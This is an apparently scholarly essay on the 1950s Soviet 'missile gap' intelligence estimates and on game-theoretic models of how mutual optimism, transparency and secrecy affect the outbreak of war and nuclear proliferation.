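In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a similar rocket. Late that year the American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash programme. Kaplan argues that the Air Force had just replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the same number. He may be too harsh, because the successful test was new evidence. But one test could not show how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, and the figure of 500 was unchanged from the bomber forecast, which had already proved wrong.

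Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear. On 5 February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts who assessed such statements that June accepted this one as fact. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* quotes his explanation to his son that "the important thing was that Americans believed in our power". This is the incentive to mislead that Fearon describes. The bluff worked for a few years, but it also gave Americans a reason to build more missiles.

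The CIA could follow Soviet test flights by radar and radio. A panel of outside experts had expected 30 to 40 ICBM tests by July 1959, but when it met that August, it learned of only 25. It concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace, and the next estimates dropped the idea of a crash effort. The agencies also began to count launchers, the sites from which missiles can be fired, because a missile without a launcher is no immediate threat.

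The table gives their successive figures, including those from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, the September 1961 estimate known as NIE 11-8/1-61. The last row comes from a classified history by two CIA officers, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird reprint.

| Estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 | Air Force view (1961; mid-1963) |
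|---|---|---|---|
| NIE 11-8-59, approved February 1960 | 140–200 (mid-year) | 350–450 | 185; 640 |
| NIE 11-8-60, August 1960 | No agreed figure: Army and Navy about 50, CIA higher (mid-year) | No agreed figure: Army and Navy 200, CIA director 400 | About 200; 700 |
| NIE 11-8-61, June 1961 | 50–100 (mid-year) | 150–300 | At least 120; 550 |
| NIE 11-8/1-61, September 1961 | 10–25 (September) | 75–125 | About 50; about 250 |
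| Later count | 4 (mid-year) | 91 | |

Even the September estimate was too high for 1961, though its forecast for 1963 was accurate. The United States put its first ICBM into service in September 1959 and, according to the Arms Control Association, never had fewer deployed than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

The agencies had misread a technical choice. The first Soviet ICBM, which they called the SS-6, was powerful and reliable, but its supercooled fuel could not stay in the missile for long and each site needed a huge amount of equipment. So Soviet leaders decided to deploy only a handful and develop a smaller successor. American analysts saw the SS-6 tests continue and took them as a sign that the missile would soon be deployed across the Soviet Union.

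### Corona and Penkovsky

The analysts had the difficult task of proving that something was absent. Suppose the Soviet Union had 160 launchers, grouped eight to a site, which makes 20 sites. If reconnaissance covers a random tenth of the places where a site could be, the chance of missing all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If it covers half, the chance is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. With only two sites, the chances of missing both are 81% and 25%, respectively. Photographs of a small area are therefore weak evidence of how many missiles exist, while wide coverage can rule out a large force.

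The U-2 could not provide wide coverage. Eisenhower stopped the flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. On 1 May 1960 Soviet air defences shot down Francis Gary Powers, who was due to fly over suspected missile sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, and the flights ended for good. As late as August 1960, the agencies could not positively identify any operational launch site outside the test range.

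That same month Corona, a secret American satellite programme, returned its first usable film. One mission produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. The satellite pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, but they improved over the following year. By September 1961 the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the territory where ICBM sites were most likely. They had found five confirmed or possible sites. If the Soviet Union had built 20, they should have found about ten.

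Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, gave the CIA and British intelligence information that satellites could not. He contacted them in August 1960 and first met their officers in April 1961. He told them that the missile gap was a hoax, that the Soviet missile force was tiny and that Khrushchev was bluffing. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. His documents showed how Soviet missile units worked, which helped analysts interpret what they saw.

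His report on the hoax was not enough to settle the matter. When the agencies issued their estimate of 50 to 100 launchers a few weeks later, in June, they admitted that they could not tell whether they had found so little because their coverage was poor or because there was little to find. Satellite pictures from that summer resolved the question. In *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*, Cabell (1961) wrote for President Kennedy early that September that 50 to 100 was "probably too high" and that Soviet leaders had been conducting foreign policy from a weaker position than they implied. On 21 September the agencies cut the figure to between 10 and 25, though the Air Force dissented and put it at about 50. Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop published the main finding, a few weeks before the administration officially disclosed Soviet weakness.

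The new pictures calmed Washington about an attack on the United States but could only confirm the fears of its European allies. They confirmed about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of America's NATO allies. Soviet planners apparently wanted more of these than the Americans had supposed.

### Why the error lasted

The Air Force had an interest in high estimates, because a large Soviet bomber or missile force justified a large American one. Its estimates were almost always the highest. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. In June 1961 they correctly estimated that the Soviet Union had only "a few" launchers, though they may have been right partly because a low number suited them. Budgets cannot explain the whole error, since the State Department did not buy missiles and also leaned towards the high side in 1960.

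Politicians chose among the competing estimates. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made the Atlas ICBM, told Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. In 1958 Symington took him to confront the CIA's director, Allen Dulles. Kennedy made the gap a theme of his presidential campaign, and in October 1960 he said on television that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. The Arms Control Association accepts that Kennedy relied on estimates that the agencies later lowered, though he preferred the Air Force's figures to those from administration officials.

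The public also misunderstood what the estimates measured. Until January 1960, the Defense Department described how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, and people compared that number with how many the United States planned to build. That month, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates switched to the number the Soviet Union would probably build. The change was an improvement, but senators treated it as a trick. When Dulles testified a week later, Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the measure had changed. Dulles told the senators that reports of Soviet test failures came from highly sensitive sources, so he could not easily show them why he believed the lower figure.

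Secrecy and self-interest don't explain the reasoning of the analysts, who had seen the classified evidence. Jonathan Renshon, a political scientist, made the missile gap a case study of "biased overestimation" in 2009. The documents contain good examples of it. Inlow, the chief of the CIA's missile branch, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody had seen any trace of them. Army intelligence argued in 1960 that this absence was important evidence, and that ignoring it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The Air Force said that the sites were there and that reconnaissance had missed them. It believed that Moscow wanted decisive superiority over the United States, so it read a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. In the terms of the earlier worked example, it was so sure the rival was greedy that no ordinary observation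 could change its mind.

British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence as the Americans but started with different assumptions, and they judged the Soviet ICBM force more accurately. This suggests that the Americans could have made a better estimate before Corona. The British did worse on medium-range missiles, which suggests that sensible assumptions are no substitute for photographs.

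The Arms Control Association thinks the pattern has recurred ever since. It cites the Rumsfeld Commission of 1998, which concluded that several emerging missile states could deploy ICBMs within five years. The term "gap" is also still in use, as in a dispute over a supposed "deterrence gap" that the defence website War on the Rocks featured in May 2026.

### The Minuteman decision and Wohlstetter's reply

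The American missile programme kept growing despite new evidence against a missile gap, which suggests that fear of a gap was not its main cause. The programme centred on Minuteman, a solid-fuelled missile that crews could keep ready in an underground silo. Eisenhower's final plans called for several hundred. By February 1961 the new administration was already backing away from the claim of a missile gap, yet in March Kennedy asked Congress to double Minuteman production capacity. After the September estimate, the approved force grew to about 800 in the next budget. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara capped it at 1,000 in late 1964.

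Some of Kennedy's White House advisers thought the country no longer needed so many missiles. The Air Force wanted far more, several thousand in some proposals, and had strong support in Congress. McNamara was already fighting the Air Force over a new bomber. The figure of 1,000 was therefore partly a political compromise. The lower estimates of Soviet missiles may have helped him resist the largest demands, but they did not bring the force down to the size Eisenhower had planned.

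McNamara gave a further reason in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967. He said that in 1961 the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs but the industry to build a great many, and a cautious planner had to prepare for that. With better information about Soviet plans, he argued, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. The September 1961 estimate supports his account of the uncertainty. The agencies judged that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers and could add 100 or even 150 a year from about 1963. Corona had corrected the count of existing missiles, but the worst case now depended on how many more the Soviet Union might build.

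Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had warned in the 1950s that American bombers were vulnerable to surprise attack, disputed critics' claim that constant American exaggeration drove the arms race. In *Foreign Policy* in 1974, he compared the forecasts that defence secretaries gave Congress in the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed. For years the forecasts had been too low, and often even the top of the range fell short. The Soviet Union passed the United States in number of ICBMs around 1970.

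His evidence is a strong objection to the claim that governments always assume the worst. It does not vindicate the estimates of the 1950s, and it covers years when the Americans could count Soviet silos but still had to guess how many more Moscow would build. McNamara believed that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. If he was right, the forecasts were too low partly because American officials underestimated how threatening 1,000 Minuteman missiles looked to Moscow.

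## Mutual optimism about who would win

During the missile gap, American analysts overestimated Soviet strength. Overestimating a rival usually makes a government warier of starting a war. The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey worried about the opposite error. In *The Causes of War* (1973) he argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength," typically because each overestimates its own chances. They learn who is stronger by fighting, and peace becomes possible once they agree on this.

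If Blainey is right, an accurate picture of both sides' forces should prevent some wars. The economist Donald Wittman formalized the idea in a 1979 article on how wars end. He reasoned that the two sides estimate their chances of winning from different sources, so their estimates need not add up to 100 percent. Fearon applied the same arithmetic to how wars begin.

### When no settlement satisfies both sides

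Suppose states A and B dispute a territory, and the winner of a war would take all of it. Let *x* be the share of the territory, from 0 to 1, that A gets in a peaceful settlement. A puts its own chance of winning at *pA*, and B puts A's chance at *pB*. War would cost them *cA* and *cB*, as fractions of what the territory is worth to each.

A expects *pA* − *cA* from a war, so it will accept any share at least that large. B thinks its own chance of winning is 1 − *pB*, so it expects 1 − *pB* − *cB* from a war. A settlement leaves B with 1 − *x*, which is at least as good as war if *x* is no more than *pB* + *cB*. The bargaining range, meaning the settlements that both sides prefer to war, therefore runs from *pA* − *cA* up to *pB* + *cB*. It vanishes when the bottom is higher than the top, which happens when

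*pA* − *pB* > *cA* + *cB*

No settlement satisfies both sides if they disagree about A's chance of winning by more than the combined cost of war. The table shows this for costs of 0.1 each.

| | A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of A's chance | A wants at least | B will concede up to | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side informed | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | None |
| Both share what they know | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.6 |
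| Only A learns more | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.5 |

At first the two sides' estimates are 0.3 apart, more than the total cost of war of 0.2, so the sides cannot agree. Sharing information brings the estimates within 0.05 of each other and opens a wide range of settlements. The last row shows that informing only one side can be enough, if that side was the one that was too optimistic.

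Informing one side can also do harm. Suppose A and B put their own chances of winning at 0.5 and 0.4 and could settle. A's spies then discover that B's reserves are badly trained, which B's own generals have not admitted to themselves. A raises its estimate to 0.7, perhaps correctly, but B stays at 0.4, and the bargaining range disappears.

This can happen even if one side expects to lose. If A gives itself a 40% chance and B gives A only 10%, the gap is again 0.3, although A thinks it will probably lose. The cost of war matters as much as the disagreement. Two estimates cannot differ by more than 1, so if the costs add up to 1 or more, optimism cannot remove the bargaining range. The costs of a nuclear war over a border province would easily exceed 1, but those of a short campaign against a weak army over something the attacker values highly would not.

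### The dice game

The condition does not explain why the two estimates differ so much. Blainey attributed the optimism to moods that had little to do with the facts. Fearon asked whether rational leaders could also be mutually optimistic. He pointed out that they should realise there is only one true probability that A would win, so some settlement must be better for both than war. Ignorance alone therefore cannot explain a war between them.

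Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, went further and argued that mutual optimism could never lead rational leaders to fight. They illustrate the argument with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own roll. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

A naive Alice would play with a 4, 5 or 6, because those numbers beat an average roll. But Bob reasons the same way, so he plays only with a 4 or more. If Alice has a 4, she can at best tie with a willing Bob, so she should decline. Bob also declines with a 4. Now each of them knows that the other plays only with a 5 or 6, so a 5 can at best tie, and both decline with a 5 too. That leaves only the 6s, and two 6s make a tie for which both players pay a fee, so neither plays even with a 6.

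A leader may be hopeful about a war because of a favourable secret report on the army's training or an ally's reliability. If the enemy is willing to fight, it has probably had a favourable report too, so a rational leader should become less hopeful. Fey and Ramsay prove a general theorem along these lines. For war to happen, each side's chance of winning, averaged over all the situations in which war occurs, would have to exceed its share of the settlement by at least its cost of fighting. The two chances add up to 1, and so do the two shares, so both conditions can hold only if 1 is at least as large as 1 plus the costs of war, which is impossible.

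Their theorem still holds if leaders are irrational in some ways, such as ignoring unpleasant news or failing to notice what a missing signal implies. It can fail if a leader has ruled out the truth, or if the two sides began with different beliefs that private information doesn't explain.

On this basis, the paper doubted that optimism caused the First World War and suggested preventive war as an alternative explanation. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, had written of beating the enemy while Germany could still come out of the struggle fairly well.

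### Can one side start a war alone?

The theorem depends on the assumptions that war happens only if both states choose to stand firm, and that either state can instead choose a settlement whose terms are the same whichever state chooses it. Fey and Ramsay made these assumptions to isolate mutual optimism from other causes of war, and said that the assumptions need not hold in every conflict.

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2011) objected that these assumptions let one state impose peace on another that would rather fight. In one of their examples, each side has an even chance of winning and war costs each a quarter of the prize, so war is worth a quarter of the prize to each. The available settlement gives one side four fifths and the other one fifth. The second side would do better to fight, but in Fey and Ramsay's model it cannot, because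 the first side can prevent war by choosing to negotiate. Neither side has private information in this example, so optimism has nothing to do with the result.

Their own model is the standard one in this field. One state holds a territory, and a dissatisfied challenger may attack to get it. The holder makes a single offer, and rejecting it means war. For example, the challenger might be either strong, with a 75% chance of winning, or weak, with a 25% chance, and only the challenger knows which. If war costs each side a tenth of the territory's value, a strong challenger will accept as little as 65% of the territory, and a weak one as little as 15%.

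If the holder offers 65%, any challenger accepts and the holder keeps 35%. If it offers 15%, a weak challenger accepts and the holder keeps 85%, but a strong challenger fights, and war is worth only 15% to the holder. The low offer gives the holder more on average if it thinks the chance of facing a strong challenger is below about 71%. War breaks out when a holder this optimistic meets a strong challenger. Slantchev and Tarar call this combination mutual optimism, and in their model war happens if and only if it is present.

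War can break out even when the two sides' estimates are close. Suppose the holder thinks there is a 70% chance that the challenger is strong, and so puts the challenger's chance of winning at 60%, while a strong challenger knows that it is 75%. The difference of 0.15 is less than the 0.2 that war would destroy, so both would prefer some settlements to war. The holder still gambles on the low offer, because the challenger might be weak.

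Fey and Ramsay had anticipated part of this. Once the challenger rejects the low offer, the holder knows the challenger is strong and would gladly offer 65%. With a hot line, the holder would make that offer and there would be no war. Slantchev and Tarar answer that a holder who could always make one more offer before the fighting started would never concede anything, because the challenger could not force it to. Also, if challengers come in more than two strengths, a holder may still be optimistic after a first rejection.

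Slantchev and Tarar also think the dice game is a poor model of a crisis. A gambler with a 6 wants to hide it so that the other player will bet. A strong state in a crisis wants to show its strength to get good terms without a fight, but a weak state wants to look strong too. Willingness to fight is therefore a much less reliable sign of strength than willingness to bet.

The answer depends on whether we assume that a state that prefers war can start one without the other's consent. Real states can, and the threat that they will makes the other side offer concessions. Slantchev and Tarar are right on that point, so the 2007 theorem does not show that mutual optimism is harmless in an actual crisis.

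### Later replies

In their next paper, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) accept that one state can start a war alone, but they object that only the holder is uncertain in Slantchev and Tarar's model, so optimism can hardly be mutual. They also object to calling a state optimistic because it expects its offer to succeed. They show that when both sides have private information and either can attack, war can occur even if only one side is optimistic, and peace can last even if both are.

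War can occur even when both sides are pessimistic. A leader's decision to hold back matters only if the rival holds back too, and a rival that holds back has probably had bad news about its own forces. A leader with mediocre prospects may therefore conclude that they can beat this particular rival. Fey and Ramsay also find that if the peaceful outcome is fixed in advance and both sides are optimistic and at peace, giving just one of them full information must lead to war. This is a stronger version of the danger in the spying example above.

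Alexandre Debs, a political scientist at Yale, defends the theory in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* (2020). He argues that a state may fight because it has good news about the balance of power or because its resolve is so high that it will fight against the odds, and its enemy cannot tell which. In the dice game, this would be like adding some players who enjoy the game enough to bet on a 2. If Alice had a 5, she could then stay confident when Bob agreed to play, because he might be one of those players.

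Debs thinks something like this happened in July 1914. When Russia ordered general mobilisation, which was certain to bring on a European war, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated. Russian officials arguably had little confidence in victory but were resolved to fight. Leaders also had reason to discount their enemies' public predictions of a quick win, since governments can make such predictions to raise morale without believing them.

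The dispute is only about whether "mutual" belongs in the explanation. None of these authors denies that private information can lead to war, and Fey and Ramsay explicitly say they do not. Someone deciding what to disclose has more need to know which side is too optimistic and whether the disclosure will reach that side.

### How a partial disclosure can raise the risk

In the model of the holder and the challenger, reducing uncertainty does not always reduce the chance of war, although Fey notes in a 2015 paper that scholars have concluded from this literature that it does. Suppose the holder thinks there is an 80% chance that the challenger is strong. It offers 65%, and there is no war. The holder then receives an intelligence report on the challenger's army. Such reports correctly identify a weak army 90% of the time, but mistake a strong army for a weak one 30% of the time.

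If the report says "weak," the holder lowers its estimate of the chance that the challenger is strong from 80% to 57%. The holder then makes the low offer, and a strong challenger fights. The chance of war rises from zero without the report to 24% with it, which is the 80% chance that the challenger is strong multiplied by the 30% chance that the report wrongly calls a strong challenger weak. The holder still does better on average by reading the report than by ignoring it. A perfect report would bring the chance of war back to zero.

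This is a reason to be careful with partial transparency. A little information can embolden a cautious government without making its estimates accurate, and the damage is greatest when the information understates the other side's strength.

### Why states keep each other guessing

The incentive to mislead that Fearon describes partly explains why two states do not just share their private information. But a state can sometimes prove its claims easily. David Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, points out that soldiers and leaders have found many credible ways to do so. In 1887, for instance, the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, showed the Russians the text of a secret treaty. The difficulty of being believed therefore does not fully explain why states withhold information.

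Most models of war assume that states have private information from the start. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori 2008), two states begin with no secrets. Each decides how much military capacity to build, then they bargain, and if bargaining fails they fight with what they have built. Across a large class of such models, states have an incentive to keep each other guessing about how much they built, even though this creates a risk of war.

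If a rival were certain that a state had built a strong army, the rival would concede, and the state could have saved money by building a weak one. If the rival were certain that the army was weak, it would concede nothing, and the state would wish it had built a stronger one. A state therefore does better by being unpredictable, like a poker player who bluffs some of the time.

Meirowitz and Sartori think this explains why states spend large sums on secrecy and why they often disagree about the balance of power. It also suggests that voluntary transparency is fragile, because a government that publishes its order of battle this year has a reason to build something unlisted next year. Monitoring that the government cannot easily evade would be more durable, though the model does not show that states would agree to it.

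### Evidence from disputes and alliances

Researchers cannot survey the private hopes of past governments, so they have looked for proxies. Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, used the balance of power. In his model, a challenger does not know the least that the defender would accept. Reed finds, both formally and statistically, that this uncertainty is greatest when two states are about equally strong, and that militarised conflict is then more likely.

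The balance of power is a rough measure of what leaders believe, and equal states may fight more often for other reasons, such as one overtaking the other. *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016), by Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub, used a better measure, secret alliances. A state with a secret ally expects help that its rival does not know about, so it has good grounds to rate its chances higher than its rival does. Historians can now read these treaties. Bas and Schub found that optimism from this source made conflict more likely.

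This is about as close as anyone has come to observing the mechanism in real disputes. The weakness is that a government that already expects a war is more likely to look for secret allies, so the expectation might explain both the treaty and the fighting. Secret alliances were also most common before 1918, when a promise of troops was easier to hide than it would be now.

*How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, by the same two scholars, concerns the uncertainty that remains even when two governments have identical information, because war is partly a matter of luck. Bas and Schub argue that this uncertainty makes states more careful on average, and that earlier measures, including the balance of power, were too imprecise to show this. Other scholars expect it to cause miscalculation. Bas and Schub's argument is compatible with the claim that mutual optimism leads to war.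 Governments that both put the odds at fifty-fifty are as uncertain as they could be, but they agree, so the bargaining range between them is intact.

### Evidence on overconfidence

In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Dominic Johnson and colleagues had laboratory volunteers play the leaders of rival countries and compared their expectations with their results. Players expected to do better than they did, and the more overconfident they were, the more likely they were to attack. This links optimism to aggression directly, but unlike real leaders, the players had no general staff to advise them and no real soldiers at risk.

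Much better evidence now exists on the people who do advise governments. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) reports surveys of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were attending four advanced military education programmes that included the survey in the curriculum, so over 90% took part in most classes. Each survey asked them how likely it was that each of 30 to 40 statements about military, economic and political affairs was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The officials made 63,130 judgments.

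They were much too confident. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About two thirds would have scored better by answering "50%" to every question. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they did have some relevant knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Being less certain about every answer would have improved the scores of 96% of them.

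An official can be too sure of defeat as well as of victory, so general overconfidence isn't the same as optimism. Another of Friedman's results comes closer to Blainey's idea. For 280 questions, he randomly gave some officials a statement and others its opposite. For example, some judged whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others judged whether ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but they added up to 110%, and the total was above 100% for 244 of the 280 questions. People seem to find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false.

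Something similar may happen when two general staffs each ask whether their own side would win. If it does, the wording of the question alone could push their estimates about 0.1 apart, which is half the total cost of war in the worked example. Friedman suggests this link with mutual optimism but did not test it. None of the officials he studied was judging a war against an opponent who was also judging them.

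The survey also measured quick intuition, whereas officials spend far longer on a real war plan, and a committee may catch individual errors or reinforce them. Still, Friedman found the same overconfidence in all nineteen classes, and it was worse for predictions than for judgments about present facts.

### Optimism that disclosure cannot correct

Transparency reduces the part of a disagreement that comes from ignorance, and states may be able to settle even if some disagreement remains. In the first row of the table, the two estimates were 0.3 apart. If hidden facts accounted for 0.2 of this gap and wishful thinking for 0.1, full disclosure would leave a gap smaller than the cost of war, and the states could settle. If wishful thinking accounted for 0.25, they would be unable to settle even after full disclosure.

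Two governments can also agree on all the facts but disagree about what they mean for a war. The mistakes about trenches and machine guns in 1914 were of this kind. By early 2022, Western governments had watched Russian forces gather around Ukraine for months, and most Western analysts shared Moscow's view that Russia would win because it had more resources. Counting tanks did not show how well their crews would be supplied or how hard the Ukrainians would fight.

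Disagreements of this kind are hard to resolve through disclosure because each side interprets new facts using the theory that led it to disagree. A general who believes in the offensive will see a rival's new fortifications as an obstacle to go around. Observing the rival's exercises may help more than reading a list of its equipment, since exercises show how its forces perform together, though a state can also design exercises to mislead observers.

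Bias may be easier to reduce than its prevalence suggests. Before the survey, Friedman gave a random group of officials a two-minute text explaining that earlier classes had been overconfident, with a graph of their errors. These officials had an average error score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who didn't read it. Lower is better, and answering "50%" to every question would score 0.250. Nearly all of the gain came from greater caution. Each official took only one survey, so we don't know how long the improvement lasts. But a government can train its own staff this way without its rival's consent and without revealing anything about its forces.

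## Exposing weakness and choosing what to reveal

Accurate information about a rival can also lead a government to go to war. If spies learn where an enemy keeps its bombers, an attack becomes easier and more likely to succeed. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949, but it knew too little about the Soviet nuclear programme to destroy it with a limited strike. A list of Soviet sites would have removed that obstacle.

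Two sides that agree on who would win a war can normally settle, so a visibly weak state should end up making concessions rather than fighting. But if the weak state is about to become strong, it can later take back whatever it gives up today, so it cannot credibly promise to keep a deal. This is known as a commitment problem, and its rival may prefer to start a preventive war while still ahead.

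### Watching a rival arm

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory that yields an income every year. A has a 70% chance of winning a war, but B is developing a weapon that would cut this to 30%. The winner takes all the income from then on, and damage from the war costs each side a tenth of the income every year. A looks ten years ahead.

War now would give A 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of the income a year, or 6 over ten years. Suppose B is certain to have its weapon next year. B can offer A this year's entire income, which is worth 1. After that, war would be worth only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 a year to A, so B will concede only 0.2 a year. Accepting would therefore give A 1 + (9 × 0.2) = 2.8 in total. This is less than the 6 it expects from war now, so A attacks even though B has offered everything it can.

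If B's success is uncertain, A may prefer to wait. Let λ be the chance that B gets the weapon in the coming year. If B fails, A can still fight next year, which would be worth 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. Waiting is therefore worth up to

1 + 1.8λ + 5.4(1 − λ)

This is more than 6 only if λ is below about 11%.

The example simplifies a model from Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe's *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), which compares a rival that can watch a weapons programme closely with one that sees nothing until the programme succeeds. If A can watch closely, it waits until B is on the verge of success and then attacks, because λ is by then close to 100%. If A sees nothing, it has to guess. If it thinks success is equally likely in any of the next fifteen years, the chance that B succeeds in a given year, if it has not already done so, starts at 1 in 15 and first passes 11% in the eighth year, when it reaches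 1 in 8. By then there is a 7 in 15 chance, or 47%, that B has already succeeded, so secrecy has cut the chance of war from near certainty to about half.

B could announce that its programme is going slowly, but A would ignore this because B would say so whether or not it was true. Bas and Coe note that a state whose programme really is slow may gain by letting inspectors prove it, while a state close to success does better to delay them. Refusing inspections may therefore alarm the rival.

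### The Soviet bomb and the Six-Day War

In a private note in June 1946, President Harry Truman wrote "drop one on Stalin", and senior officials in his administration seriously considered a preventive attack. American intelligence expected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1953, with a small chance of one in 1951 or 1952. The test took place in August 1949. Bas and Coe argue that the United States held back partly because it thought it had years to decide, and that Soviet secrecy sustained this mistake. Soviet leaders also delayed the test until they had material for more bombs, because the weeks after a first test would have been a good time to attack them.

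Historians usually give other reasons why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. Marc Trachtenberg and others emphasise that the United States had demobilised most of its army and that the Soviet Union could have overrun much of Europe. George Quester and Scott Silverstone emphasise moral objections to an unprovoked war that would kill millions of civilians. Bas and Coe reply that the United States rebuilt its forces in two years once the Korean War had begun, and could have done so earlier if it had felt any urgency. They accept that their model cannot show which reason mattered most. We would expect to see unreadiness and moral doubt whether American leaders had ruled out an attack or only postponed the decision.

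Their second nuclear case is the war of June 1967 between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Neither Israel nor Egypt had a deliverable nuclear weapon, but Israel was much closer to one, so in the model Egypt had the stronger reason to strike. On one reading of recently declassified documents, Israeli leaders saw Egyptian troop movements into the Sinai as preparation for a strike on their reactor at Dimona, and they attacked first. Many historians dispute this account, and Bas and Coe use it to illustrate their logic without claiming to settle the history.

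The two governments had also seen what nuclear weapons did for other states. Bas and Coe expect fewer preventive wars when nobody knows what the next military invention will do, because most inventions change the balance of power only a little. Evidence that a coming weapon will be decisive can therefore raise the risk of war even if it doesn't show who is ahead.

### When secrecy invites the attack

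Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (2014) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about transparency. In its model, a state chooses whether to arm. If its rival can see that choice perfectly, the threat of preventive war is enough to stop the state from arming, and peace prevails.

In the worked example, A's threat of war leaves B with 0.4 of the income a year if B stays unarmed. If B arms and A attacks in time, B can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If B gets the weapon unnoticed, it can keep 0.8. B therefore gains by arming only if the chance that A will catch it in time is below two thirds, so with perfect transparency B does not arm.

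Without transparency, B may try to arm before A can stop it. A knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that B is arming. Debs and Monteiro add that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely its victims are to be innocent, because few states will dare to arm when they expect such an attack to succeed. They apply the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. David Lake, a political scientist whose account of that war they had challenged, explains on the blog Duck of Minerva that the argument depends on a delay between investing in weapons and changing the balance of power, during which the rival can attack.

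The two models involve different secrets. Bas and Coe's 2012 model assumes that the programme exists and will continue, so the secret is how far it has progressed. In Debs and Monteiro's model, it is the decision to start. Transparency at the start can deter a programme that a state would abandon rather than fight over. Once a state has committed to a programme, a rival can use reports of its progress to decide when to strike.

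In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) model a state that chooses whether to invest in a nuclear programme its rival observes imperfectly. The rival waits to attack until success looks near. Because chance determines when the programme advances and when the rival notices, the model can produce surprise successes, crises over suspected progress and mistaken wars. They found that the progress of real nuclear programmes, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explained most of the encounters between a state seeking the bomb and a potential attacker. They also concluded that better monitoring may encourage proliferation. A likely reason is that a rival confident in its monitoring is more willing to delay an attack, which makes it safer for a state to start a programme.

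### Deterrence by doubt

A weak state may want to hide that it has no weapons programme. Saddam Hussein refused to clear up doubts about Iraq's weapons in part because he thought the truth would embolden his enemies. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, argue that such doubt can sometimes benefit the stronger side as well.

In their model, a big power has advanced weapons and a small power can pay to develop some. The small power does not know whether the big power's leader is a dove, a hawk or an opportunist. A dove never attacks, a hawk always does, and an opportunist attacks only if the small power is probably unarmed. Inspectors never make mistakes, but the small power can refuse them.

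Suppose the chance of facing a hawk is 10% and the chance of facing an opportunist is 50%. If attacked, the small power loses 10 if it is unarmed and 6 if it is armed. A weapons programme costs 2 and succeeds half the time. If inspectors reveal everything, an unarmed state has a 60% chance of being attacked and an expected loss of 6. Only a hawk would attack an armed state, so its expected loss is 0.6. The programme is worth half the difference, or 2.7, which is more than it costs, so the small power pays for it.

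Now suppose the small power refuses inspections, and doubt about whether it is armed deters most opportunists, so the chance of attack is 20% either way. Its expected loss is 2 if unarmed and 1.2 if armed. The programme is worth only 0.4, so the small power does not pursue it. The big power therefore faces fewer armed states by choosing not to inspect.

Doubt about whether a secretive state is armed deters attack only if some secretive states really have weapons. An opportunist who was certain that none did would attack them all. Baliga and Sjöström explain why an armed state might keep quiet even though showing its weapons would deter opportunists. A big power may fear that the state's leader is reckless enough to share weapons with terrorists, and a leader who boasts of having them may seem that reckless. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that Israel's silence about its nuclear weapons similarly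 avoids sanctions and a regional arms race.

The drawback of ambiguity is that an opportunist will sometimes attack a state that turns out to be armed. The case for ambiguity also fails if weapons are so expensive that a weak state would not buy them even under full inspection, because the big power then loses nothing by insisting on inspectors. It also depends on the big power being unable to promise credibly that it will leave an unarmed state alone. A security guarantee that the weak state believed would discourage it from arming without leading to mistaken attacks.

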